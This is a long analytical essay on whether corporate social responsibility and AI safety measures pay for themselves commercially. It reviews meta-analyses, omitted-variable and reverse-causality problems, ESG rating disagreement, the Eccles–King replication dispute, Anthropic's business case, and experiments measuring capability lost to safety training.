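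*Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) reanalyzed the same 33,878 observations and found that correlations reported in economics, finance and accounting journals were about half as large as those reported in journals on social issues in management.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. At 0.1, CSR statistically accounts for 1% of the variation in financial performance (0.1 squared). Suppose we take 100 companies from the more responsible half of a large sample, and that both measures follow a bell curve. If there were no link, about 50 of the companies would also be in the more profitable half. With a correlation of 0.1, about 53 would be, and with the corrected figure of 0.36, about 62. Knowing that a company is responsible therefore barely helps in guessing whether it is profitable.

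A weak correlation between corporate responsibility and returns can still amount to a lot of money. Suppose companies earn an average return of 5% on their assets, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the correlation is 0.1, a company one standard deviation more responsible than average has an expected return of 5.8%. On $10 billion of assets, the extra 0.8 points come to $80 million a year.

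Even a correlation of zero between CSR and profit would support the view that safety pays for itself. Accountants calculate profit after subtracting what the company spent on CSR, so a zero correlation would mean that responsible companies had done as well as others despite the expense. If acting responsibly were usually expensive, responsible companies should be noticeably less profitable, and across hundreds of studies they aren't. This is the best evidence for the view, provided that profit isn't what makes companies responsible. But Orlitzky and colleagues concluded that each affects the other. In the studies that used statistical methods meant to deal with such problems, Vishwanathan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.02, which would reduce the $80 million to $16 million.

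The correlations also vary widely around these averages. Vishwanathan and colleagues estimated that 95% of the true correlations in different settings lie between −0.14 and 0.27. If they are normally distributed, the correlation is negative in about a quarter of settings. An AI developer can't tell from the average whether its own setting is one of these.

### How much the mechanisms explain

Vishwanathan and colleagues also tested four of the mechanisms. For each one, they estimated how strongly it is associated with CSR and, holding the other factors constant, with financial performance. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the link between CSR and financial performance that passes through that mechanism.

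| | Link with CSR | Link with financial performance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reputation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Support from existing stakeholders | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Lower risk | −0.04 (CSR goes with less risk) | −0.09 (risk goes with lower performance) | 0.004 |
| More capacity to innovate | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The products add up to about 0.015, and the link that passes through none of the four mechanisms is 0.06, so the mechanisms account for about 20% of the total. Support from existing stakeholders, the mechanism closest to Jones's argument about trust, contributes the least and is only borderline significant.

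For the example company with $10 billion of assets, a better reputation would be worth about $4 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a six-week delay. Reputation would pay for expensive safety measures only if its effect were far larger than researchers have found in ordinary companies. The effect could be larger in AI, since trust may matter more to people who buy a product they can't inspect.

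Vishwanathan and colleagues think 80% remains unexplained because researchers have measured the four mechanisms incompletely or have missed others. Some of it may not be an effect of CSR at all. Their measures are also rather broad. Capacity to innovate, for example, includes research spending as a share of sales, so the innovation result may show only that companies that spend on CSR also spend on research. It doesn't establish Porter's claim that constraints make companies more inventive.

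They define "strategic CSR" as the part that appears to do some social good and also benefits the company financially, and they accept that other CSR may lose money. For AI too, the most defensible view seems to be that some safety measures pay for themselves and others may not. Protecting a model's weights from theft probably pays for itself, because the developer owns the weights. A filter that stops someone from getting help with a biological weapon mostly protects people who aren't customers, so the developer earns little from it unless a court, an insurer or a frightened public makes the developer bear the risk.

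### Do business buyers pay for safer AI?

In the AI version of the argument, businesses should be willing to pay more for a safer model because they bear much of the damage when a model fails. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle a million customer requests a year, and each serious error costs it $500. A safer agent that makes two serious errors per 10,000 requests instead of three prevents 100 errors and saves the company $50,000 a year. If the company's annual AI bill is $1 million, it should be willing to pay up to 5% more for the safer agent. A buyer in banking or medicine should be willing to pay a larger premium, because one error may cost far more than $500 and a regulator may ask how it happened.

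This argument works well for reliability, data protection and legal compliance. It is weaker for refusal training, because a buyer gains nothing when the model refuses someone else's dangerous request but loses something when it refuses the buyer's own harmless one. So a developer can't assume that customers who pay for a dependable model are also paying for its work to reduce catastrophic risks. Customers may still get both from the same company, and a developer that is strict about one may also be good at the other.

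Buyers also care about price. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites an AI consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, co-founder of the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open-source models were just as good. If many buyers agree, their willingness to pay a few percent more for safety won't stop them from switching to a rival that charges half as much.

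Axios also reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp. Safety may have contributed, but Claude's ability to write code may have too.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

In the race models, each developer's carelessness pushes the others to be careless too. Anthropic has long argued that competition can also push developers to be more careful, which it calls a "race to the top". One developer adopts a safety measure and gains customers, recruits or public approval. Its rivals copy the measure to avoid losing out. Standards rise across the industry, and the first developer looks for a new way to set itself apart. *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company, describes the end result as a shift in "the whole industry".

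There is some evidence that developers copy each other. Rivals soon published frameworks much like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, though they may have had other reasons, such as pressure from governments. Developers can also copy a rival that becomes less careful, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because of competition.

The two halves of the argument conflict. A safety measure wins customers only while rivals lack it, but the race to the top succeeds when rivals adopt it. In the invented example, A's extra $30 million of demand disappears once B adopts the same package, and both end up poorer although neither falls behind. The fall in the CSR correlation after 1998 fits this pattern. If AI follows it, imitation will reduce both the competitive cost of safety measures and the profit from them.

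That may be enough for Anthropic, since a company that wants the industry to be safer can accept a small loss that its rivals share. But it means that the race to the top is mainly an argument that the competitive cost will disappear, and that any business advantage from safety will be brief.

### What Anthropic told investors

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on October 26, describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. This presents safety as a commitment, not as a way to attract customers. A company can keep such a commitment at a profit or at a loss, so it isn't evidence that safety measures pay for themselves.

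Anthropic was known for caution and had to persuade investors that caution wouldn't reduce their returns, so it had an interest in arguing that safety pays. Its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The prospectus also shows that Anthropic can adopt safety measures that don't pay for themselves. It is a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its safety measures are therefore weaker evidence that safety is profitable than the same measures would be at a company run only for profit. A believer in Jones's argument would answer that this legal form makes the company trustworthy, because customers have more reason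 to rely on a promise if the directors may keep it at the shareholders' expense.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, got the impression that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound as normal as possible. This counts slightly against the view that safety measures help a company commercially. If Anthropic were sure that investors saw expensive safety measures as a commercial strength, it would have had good reason to emphasize them.

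Mowshowitz also offers reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026: customers disliked several recent Claude models, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was strong. Whatever value business buyers placed on Anthropic's reputation for safety, it did not make up for their lower opinion of its models in that period.

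## The view that such correlations cannot settle the question

Companies decide for themselves how responsible to be, and those that choose to do more also differ from the rest in size, wealth, industry and quality of management. Researchers who hold this third view argue that comparing responsible and less responsible companies mixes the effect of responsible conduct with the effects of these differences, but they don't claim that responsibility loses money.

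Pooling the studies doesn't solve this problem. Velte (2021), in *Meta-analyses on Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR)*, reviewed 54 meta-analyses and concluded that CSR increases financial performance. But a meta-analysis mainly reduces the random error from small samples. If most of the original studies didn't account for the same factor, averaging them doesn't correct the omission, and adding more studies only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

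### Factors that studies leave out

The best-known example is research spending. Most studies in the 1990s estimated the effect of CSR with a regression, a statistical method that relates an outcome to one factor while holding constant any others the researcher includes. McWilliams and Siegel (2000), in *Corporate social responsibility and financial performance*, pointed out that the usual regressions left out a company's spending on research and development, although it was known to be an important influence on performance. Companies that invest in research also tend to score well on responsibility, partly because new products and processes are often cleaner or safer than old ones. When McWilliams and Siegel added research spending, the positive link between CSR and performance disappeared.

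Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In the simplest case its size follows from a short formula:

**estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted factor × its association with responsibility)**

Suppose responsibility has no effect on profit. A company that spends one standard deviation more than average on research earns 0.5 standard deviations more profit, and a company that is one standard deviation more responsible than average spends 0.3 standard deviations more on research. A study that leaves out research spending will then report that a one standard deviation increase in responsibility raises profit by 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations. The table adds three other cases, all with invented numbers.

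| True effect of responsibility | Effect of research on profit | Association of research with responsibility | Effect that the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| −0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The false correlation of 0.15 in the top row is larger than the average correlation in most of the large meta-analyses, so a single omitted factor of ordinary strength could produce the whole link. For the company with $10 billion of assets in the earlier example, a researcher would credit $120 million a year to good conduct when the company had earned it from its laboratories.

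The bottom row counts against the argument that responsible companies would be noticeably less profitable if responsibility were expensive. In that row responsibility is expensive, but the responsible companies also do more research, and the two effects on profit cancel out. The bias can also run the other way. In the third row responsibility raises profits, but the study reports a small loss.

A good reply to McWilliams and Siegel is that some research spending may result from CSR. If a company that promises to cut pollution hires engineers to find out how, and they discover a cheaper process, the extra profit is a benefit of the promise. Michael Porter argued roughly this about environmental rules. Holding research spending constant would then remove a real benefit of CSR, and the 0.15 in the top row would be a genuine effect. The regression gives the same numbers whether the research led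 to the responsible conduct or the conduct led to the research, and company accounts rarely show which happened.

McWilliams and Siegel showed that the positive result depends on how a researcher treats one variable, but they didn't prove that CSR has no effect. Other variables, such as the quality of a company's managers, are harder to include because nobody measures them well. Good managers may run both a profitable business and a safe factory.

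### Profit as a cause of responsibility

McWilliams and Siegel aimed part of their criticism at a 1997 study by Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves. According to TIAS's *Caution* (2012), a business school's note on the dispute, they objected that the study left out a company's research spending and how heavily its industry advertises. Waddock and Graves had themselves raised a different problem, that profit might make companies more responsible.

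Waddock and Graves compared the social ratings of 469 large American companies with their financial results a year earlier and a year later. Companies with higher ratings tended to have better results in both years. Waddock and Graves attributed the link with earlier results to spare resources, which management scholars call slack. A company that has had a good year can afford to raise wages, give to charity or clean up a factory. They attributed the link with later results to good management, and suggested that profit and responsibility reinforce each other in a "virtuous circle".

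Responsibility can correlate with later profit without increasing it, because profitable companies tend to stay profitable. Next year's profit can't fund this year's charity, but last year's profit can, and companies that were profitable last year are more likely to be profitable next year. Suppose responsibility has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous year's profit, only because profit pays for it, and profit in one year has a correlation of 0.6 with profit two years later. If nothing else connects them, responsibility will have a correlation of 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6) with the following year's profit.

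A researcher can reduce this error by comparing companies that were equally profitable beforehand. But two companies with the same profit last year may have different prospects, and managers who expect a good year may start spending before the money arrives.

Profitable companies can also get better ratings without behaving any better. Rating agencies rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and a profitable company can afford to employ more people to write its sustainability reports and answer the agencies' questions.

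### Ratings that disagree about the same company

Most researchers can't inspect hundreds of companies, so they use these agencies' ratings to measure responsibility. In 2022 Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same companies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies have correlations above 0.9.

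Berg and colleagues also traced the sources of the disagreement. They found that 56% of it arose because agencies used different indicators for the same topic. One might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% arose because agencies covered different topics, with some rating a company's lobbying, for example, and others leaving it out. Only 6% came from differences in how they weighted the topics. An agency that rated a company well on one topic also tended to rate it well on others, which suggests that its general impression of the company influenced its ratings on individual topics.

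This somewhat helps defenders of the link between CSR and profit, because random errors make a real correlation look weaker, which is why Orlitzky and colleagues corrected their average upwards. If two agencies measured the same quality with independent errors and their ratings correlated at 0.54, a true correlation of 0.10 between responsibility and profit would appear as about 0.07 (0.10 × √0.54).

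But the correction works only if the errors are random and the agencies are trying to measure the same thing, which they aren't if one counts lobbying and another ignores it. Errors may also be related to profit. Researchers had measured social responsibility using *Fortune* magazine's ratings of companies, which came from a survey of business people. Brad Brown and Susan Perry showed in 1994 that these ratings partly reflected how well the companies had been doing financially. An error like this creates a false correlation with profit, which the correction then enlarges. For example, a false correlation of 0.07 would become about 0.10.

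### Results that vary with the journal and the method

Even with perfect ratings, the published studies might not be a fair sample of all the studies done. Suppose 1,000 teams look for a link that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 25 will find a positive link by luck and about 25 a negative one. If journals publish only the positive results, readers will see about 25 studies that all report a positive link.

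Hirsch and colleagues found a bias of this kind. The 2003 meta-analysis may also be easier to overturn than the figure of 1,000 unpublished studies suggests. Calculations of this type normally assume that the missing studies found no correlation on average, so fewer would be needed if some had found losses. The calculation also doesn't account for researchers who try ten versions of an analysis and publish the most striking one.

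There is plenty of evidence that the correlation depends on which companies are studied and how. Quazi and Richardson (2012), in *Sources of variation in linking corporate social responsibility and financial performance*, re-examined 51 of the studies in the 2003 meta-analysis and found that sample size and method were significant sources of variation in the results. Hirsch and colleagues tested 42 characteristics of the studies they pooled. Effects were stronger for industrial companies, and stronger in China than in the United States. They were smaller when researchers sorted companies into just two groups, and they changed with the statistical technique and with whether researchers controlled for company size.

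Some of this variation could be real, since responsibility may well be more profitable in some countries or industries than in others. Variation that comes from the choice of statistical technique is more worrying, because it reflects the researcher's decisions rather than anything about the companies.

The differences between academic fields are also worrying. In *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations*, the average corrected correlation was 0.22 in economics, finance and accounting journals, 0.41 in general management journals and 0.49 in journals on business ethics and social issues. Economists may use stricter methods, or researchers in each field may stop looking for errors when they get the answer they expect. But even the economists' average was positive, so skeptics can't blame the whole link on journals sympathetic to CSR.

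### The dispute over a landmark study

A 2014 study in *Management Science* seemed to avoid several of these problems. Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim followed American companies from 1993 to 2010. They reported that 90 "High Sustainability" companies, which had adopted many social and environmental policies, had higher share returns and accounting returns than 90 similar companies that had adopted few. An earlier version circulated as a working paper (Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim 2012).

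The study used propensity scores to match companies. A company's propensity score is the estimated probability that a company with its size, profitability, debt, sales and growth prospects would belong to the high-sustainability group. The researchers paired each high-sustainability company with a low-sustainability company in the same line of business that had a similar score. If the two companies in a pair are alike in everything except their policies, a difference in their later results is probably due to the policies.

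The study became the journal's most cited paper of its time. Former US vice president Al Gore used it to promote sustainable investing, and a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission cited it. Yet nobody had repeated its analysis of financial performance before King (2024) tried to in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*

Andrew King, a management scholar at Boston University, could not reproduce the matching. A footnote in the original suggested that 88 of the 90 pairs had propensity scores within 0.01 of each other. Using the same limit, King could match only nine companies on average. He then simulated the procedure under conditions that made matching easier than in real life, and still found only 12 to 20 pairs. That is too few to analyze. Loosening the limit would produce more pairs, but the companies in each pair might then differ in other ways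 that affect profit.

King didn't know exactly which companies the original researchers had used or how strictly they had matched them, and the researchers did not answer his emails. He therefore tried 1,600 versions of the analysis, drawing 400 random groups of 90 from 109 companies that fitted the description and matching each group under four different limits.

The high-sustainability companies had higher share returns in about three-quarters of the versions, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them. Their accounting returns were lower in most versions, significantly so in 109, and significantly higher in only ten. King also randomly shuffled the labels within each pair, so that "high sustainability" meant nothing, and got similar results.

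He also found that the original study's evidence was weaker than its conclusion suggested. The study made six comparisons between the two groups, two of share returns and four of accounting returns. It reported no significance tests for the accounting comparisons. It claimed that both differences in share returns were significant, but King's recalculation showed that one couldn't be, which left one significant result out of six. If there were no real differences and the six tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

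King's failure to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Under the strictest limit, a typical version that weighted all companies equally gave the high-sustainability group an advantage of 0.41% a month, or about 5% a year, but with so few pairs the difference was not significant. The test therefore can't rule out a smaller advantage that would still matter to investors.

Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim have since made several corrections to their article in *Management Science*, which they amended in *Erratum to “The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance”* (2025). IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, reported two corrections that year. One restored a missing "not", so the article now says one of the differences in share returns was not significant. The other fixed a coding error that had put the high-sustainability portfolio's advantage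 at 4.8% instead of 4.4%.

They later accepted that the footnote did not describe how they had matched the companies in their main analysis, but called this a communication problem and said that their findings still stand. King replied that "the article's causal claims collapse". The *Journal of Management Scientific Reports*, which had published his replication in 2025, carried commentaries from both sides in its first issue of 2026 (Kraimer, 2026). A comment that King submitted to *Management Science* was in an early stage of review in spring 2026.

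King's argument about causes seems stronger. The strict matching was the reason to believe the policies had produced the higher returns, and the authors now say they didn't use it in the main analysis. The 4.4% difference between the two groups of companies' returns may still be accurate.

King has challenged two other studies that gave reasons why responsibility might be profitable. In *Analyst Perceptions of Corporate Social Responsibility*, King and Saraf (2025) repeated a study by Ioannou and Serafeim which reported that stock analysts had gradually become more favorable to responsible companies. They found no evidence of a change, and an online record of replications lists the attempt as failed (FORRT, *The impact of corporate social responsibility on investment recommendations*). In *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, King (2025) judged an influential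 finding that responsible companies can raise money more easily to be "unsound" because of its method, which weakens the case that responsibility makes capital cheaper. But King wrote or co-wrote all of these critiques, and replications by researchers outside the dispute would be reassuring.

### Why profits might come out equal

In 2001, McWilliams and Siegel gave a theoretical reason to expect no correlation, even with perfect data. They treated responsibility as a product feature that some buyers are willing to pay for. Companies supply it as long as the extra revenue covers the extra cost.

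Suppose ordinary coffee costs a roaster $8 a bag and sells for $10, while coffee from well-paid farmers costs $9.50 and sells for $12. Roasters make $2.50 a bag on the second kind instead of $2, so more of them switch to it, and the added supply lowers its price to $11.50. Both kinds of roaster then make $2 a bag, and a researcher who compares them finds no link between responsibility and profit.

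Responsibility can matter to a business despite that result. The responsible roasters spend an extra $1.50 a bag and get all of it back. If one of them secretly went back to underpaying farmers, it would make $3.50 a bag until customers found out. If another raised its payments by a further $2 and its customers would pay only $1 more, its profit would fall to $1 a bag. Each company's best level of responsibility depends on its costs and customers, and at that level it gains nothing by doing more or less.

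The argument therefore undermines both other views about responsibility. Equal profits don't show that the next responsible measure will pay for itself or that a company could save money by abandoning the measures it already has.

The argument depends on companies being able to copy each other. A roaster whose reputation took twenty years to build would keep its extra 50 cents for some time, because rivals couldn't push its price down in one season. The theory is also hard to test. McWilliams and Siegel's own neutral result from 2000 fits it, but noisy ratings or a true effect of zero would produce the same result.

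### Issues that matter to a particular industry

Other researchers agree that the average is uninformative but argue that responsibility is profitable when a company concentrates on issues that affect its own business. Water use matters a great deal to a brewer but very little to a bank, which has more reason to worry about protecting customers' data. Accountants call an issue material if it could influence an investor's decision.

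The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, an American organization, began publishing lists of material issues for each industry in 2013, according to Göttsche et al. Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2015), in *Corporate Sustainability*, combined these lists with ratings of individual companies. In the version they published in 2016, companies that scored well on the material issues for their industry had higher share returns than companies that scored badly. Companies that scored well on other issues had no such advantage. This would explain why older studies, which combined useful and useless measures in a single score, found such a weak link.

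According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, Luca Berchicci and Andrew King challenged the finding with a "model uncertainty analysis", which repeats a study under many reasonable choices of method to see how much its result depends on the original choices. They reproduced the published estimate but concluded that it was a statistical artifact.

In slides from the same period, King (2021) attributed the result to an omitted variable. The materiality score was correlated with a company's sector, especially with whether it was in an extractive industry, such as oil or mining, in the 2000s. Commodity prices rose steeply for much of that decade, so a score that identified mining companies would have predicted high returns even if their conduct had no effect on returns. When Berchicci and King compared companies within the same sector, the link between the score and returns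 disappeared. The original estimate was also far from those most other models produced.

The idea could still be right, since a chemical company probably gains more from preventing explosions than from sponsoring an orchestra. But anyone who divides responsibility into many issues and companies into many industries will by chance find some combinations that predict high returns. Khan and colleagues had some protection against this because they took their list from an outside body instead of drawing it up after seeing the returns. The paper's title calls the results "first evidence", and some investors who relied on them were less cautious.

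### Comparing narrow votes

The studies discussed so far all compared companies that had chosen their own level of responsibility. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2015) examines a situation in which the choice was close to random.

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Some concern social or environmental matters, such as a request to publish data on emissions or to ban discrimination against gay employees. Shareholders may be more generous when business is good, so comparing all companies where such proposals pass with all those where they fail would be misleading. But a company where a proposal receives 50.5% of the vote is probably very similar to one where it receives 49.5%, since a few investors could have changed either result.

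Caroline Flammer compared these two groups with a method called regression discontinuity. The researcher plots the outcome, such as the change in a company's share price, against the percentage of votes in favor, then fits one line to the companies below 50% and another to those above it. If passing a proposal makes no difference, the two lines should meet at 50%. A gap there is the estimated effect of passing a proposal. The outcome may also rise gradually with support, perhaps because shareholders vote for sensible ideas, but that doesn't create a gap.

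Comparing companies where a proposal narrowly passed with those where it narrowly failed addresses both omitted variables and reverse causality. The two groups should have similar research budgets, managers and past profits, and should also be similar in ways that no database records. A profitable company may attract more votes for a proposal, but there is no reason to expect profits before the vote to jump at exactly 50% support.

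Flammer found that share prices rose by about 0.9 percentage points more on the day of the vote when a CSR proposal narrowly passed than when one narrowly failed. These votes don't bind the company's directors, who ignore some of them, so the effect of adopting a proposal should be larger. Flammer estimated it at about 1.8% of the company's value. Companies that passed proposals also had better accounting results afterwards, and their sales and output per worker grew faster, so investors' enthusiasm on the day can't explain the whole result.

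This is much better evidence that CSR can pay than a correlation from ordinary company data. But the method measures the effect only where shareholders are almost evenly divided, and they reject most social proposals by a wide margin. Proposals that come close to passing are probably cheaper or more sensible than the rest. Many also involve only a modest step, such as a report or a written policy, so we can't infer from the result whether a company would profit from closing its dirtiest factory.

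The method also fails if somebody can control whether a proposal narrowly passes or fails. Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger reported in 2019 that managers win a suspiciously large share of close votes on governance proposals. Managers can follow the count before the meeting and lobby large shareholders if they are about to lose. Proposals that narrowly pass may therefore come disproportionately from companies whose managers didn't mind losing, and those companies may differ in other ways that affect profit. The problem may be smaller for social proposals, which Bach and Metzger didn't study. Flammer's 2013 draft called the estimate "clean". The published abstract doesn't use that word and describes the close votes as a "quasi-experiment".

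A law in India let researchers study what happens when companies have much less choice about CSR spending. Since 2014 it has required companies above a certain size or level of profit to spend 2% of their average profit on CSR. Hariom Manchiraju and Shivaram Rajgopal compared companies that the law covered with those it didn't, and estimated in 2017 that it had lowered the covered companies' share prices by about 4%. Companies that spent heavily on advertising escaped the loss, perhaps because they could turn their CSR spending into goodwill among customers.

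These results seem to contradict Flammer's, but both could be correct. A measure that half of a company's shareholders voted for probably suits that company better than one a legislature requires of every large firm, so the average effect of CSR that a study finds depends on how many measures of each kind it includes.

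## Whether safety training makes models less capable

Researchers can test whether safety training makes a model less capable by copying its weights, training the copy to refuse harmful requests, and giving both versions the same exam. Apart from chance, any difference between the scores is an effect of the training. These experiments help estimate one term of the accounting identity, the value of capability lost. They also avoid most of the problems with comparing companies, since nobody can run the same company both with and without a safety measure.

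### What the experiments measure

The usual measure is a model's test score after safety training minus its score before. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the size of any drop, and as zero if the score rises. Under that definition, chance alone can produce a measured tax. Suppose the training has no effect, but chance raises half of a model's test scores by 2 points and lowers the other half by 2. The average change is zero, but the average tax is 1 point because the gains are counted as zero.

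Chance can shift scores on these tests by several points. Many of the experiments use AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Another common choice is GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level science questions in its most common version. A score near 50% on GPQA has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points on this test alone is weak evidence that a model's capability has changed.

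### Why safety training can erode other skills

A model uses mostly the same weights for everything it does. Training on refusals changes those weights to make refusals more likely, and if the training data contain no mathematics, nothing corrects the damage to the model's mathematical ability.

We can picture a model's weights as a position on a map where mathematical ability improves towards the north. If safety training moves the model three steps east and two steps south, it gets worse at mathematics, but if the move is three steps east and two steps north, it becomes both safer and better at mathematics. Sun and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the reasoning ability lost in each small training step depends only on how far the safety direction points against the reasoning direction. In the first case, the model could have kept its mathematical ability by moving only east,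 which is what several recent methods try to do.

### Early results

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, when OpenAI trained it on human feedback to make InstructGPT. Mixing in some of the text from GPT-3's original training greatly reduced these losses, and human raters liked the result just as much. The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. A model can therefore lose points on academic tests while becoming more attractive to customers.

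*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) found that the loss in capability depends on the model's size. Without retraining the models, the researchers began each task with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On a third test, of language, models of every size did slightly worse. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger measures than a prompt might still make models less capable.

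The company then trained models on human feedback and saw much the same pattern. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that small models suffered "severe" alignment taxes, while the two largest improved on tests without worked examples and held steady on tests with them.

Another early remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after training. A weight that was 0.2 before and 0.6 after would become 0.4, or another value in between. According to Young, Yong Lin and co-authors found that averaging gave the best compromise among the methods they compared. They suggest in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) that this is because, when two tasks are similar, the averaged model can draw on features that each version learned separately.

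Most of this early training aimed to make models helpful as well as safe, so it is hard to tell how the safety part alone affected their capabilities. Later experiments trained models only on refusals.

### Large losses in reasoning models

Safety training can easily damage reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two sets of examples, DirectRefusal, which puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal, and SafeChain, which puts a long chain of reasoning there. They then asked each version of the model 1,000 new harmful questions and counted the harmful answers.

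| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average score by 31 points and left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

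Reasoning training had also reduced safety, more than tripling the rate of harmful answers, so the safety training was partly repairing that damage. Any narrow training, not just safety training, can weaken skills it doesn't exercise.

DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA scores of two other 32-billion-parameter models by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one of them, a DeepSeek model, by a single point, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suspect that this model lost so little because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. SafeChain lowered the score of the other model, LIMO, by 8 points, and LIMO's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

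The DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight chips and included no mathematics or science to preserve those skills. No serious company would train a product this way. The experiment is good evidence that careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, but it doesn't measure how much capability a careful developer would have to give up.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training made models less capable because of who had written the training examples. Researchers usually take these examples from another model or from human writers, so the model being trained has to imitate an unfamiliar style as well as learn to refuse. Xie and colleagues asked the model to put each example into its own words, discarded the rewrites that rambled or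 commented on the task, and trained it on the rest, using the original wording wherever a rewrite had failed.

| Model and safety data | Reasoning score before | After original examples | After rewritten examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| 7 billion, R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| 7 billion, STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
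| 32 billion, DirectRefusal | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% | 61% |

Rewriting the examples reduced safety only slightly. The smaller model averaged 96.3% on three safety tests with the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, compared with 99.5% with the originals. A more direct test also supported the explanation. With 600 examples in total, raising the rewritten share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

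One variant of the safety training did not lower the reasoning score. Xie and colleagues used the rewritten DirectRefusal examples to train a small add-on to the 7-billion-parameter model instead of changing all its weights. The model then scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the untreated model's 57.8%, and its safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. I would want to see this result repeated on other models, because the same technique with the original examples hardly changed either score.

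The measured loss also varies between research teams. Both teams trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 43 points, while Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 18 points. The two teams' GPQA results after training were almost identical.

Other researchers have changed the training procedure rather than the examples. Suppose part of a model multiplies one signal by 2 and another by 3, then adds the results. If mathematics questions activate only the first signal, training can change the 3 to any other number without affecting mathematics. Mathematicians call the set of such harmless changes a null space. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) estimated this null space from 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics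 and programming tasks, then removed the part of every training step that fell outside it. They presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

The method Niu and colleagues tested worked well on two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven capability tests went from 58.9% to 59.1%, while its rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench test fell from 13.8% to 0.5%. Llama3-8B's average capability score fell from 43.6% to 43.0%, and its largest loss was 2.9 points, on following instructions. The method doesn't remove the trade-off, because when the researchers used more samples to protect general skills, the model kept more of those skills but became less safe.

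In their comparison with older methods on the same Qwen model, W-DOOR cut the score on a mathematics test from 74.8% to 37.2%, while BFPO left it at 74.6%. SafeRLHF lowered the score to 44.6% and more than doubled the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench. The loss from safety training therefore seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

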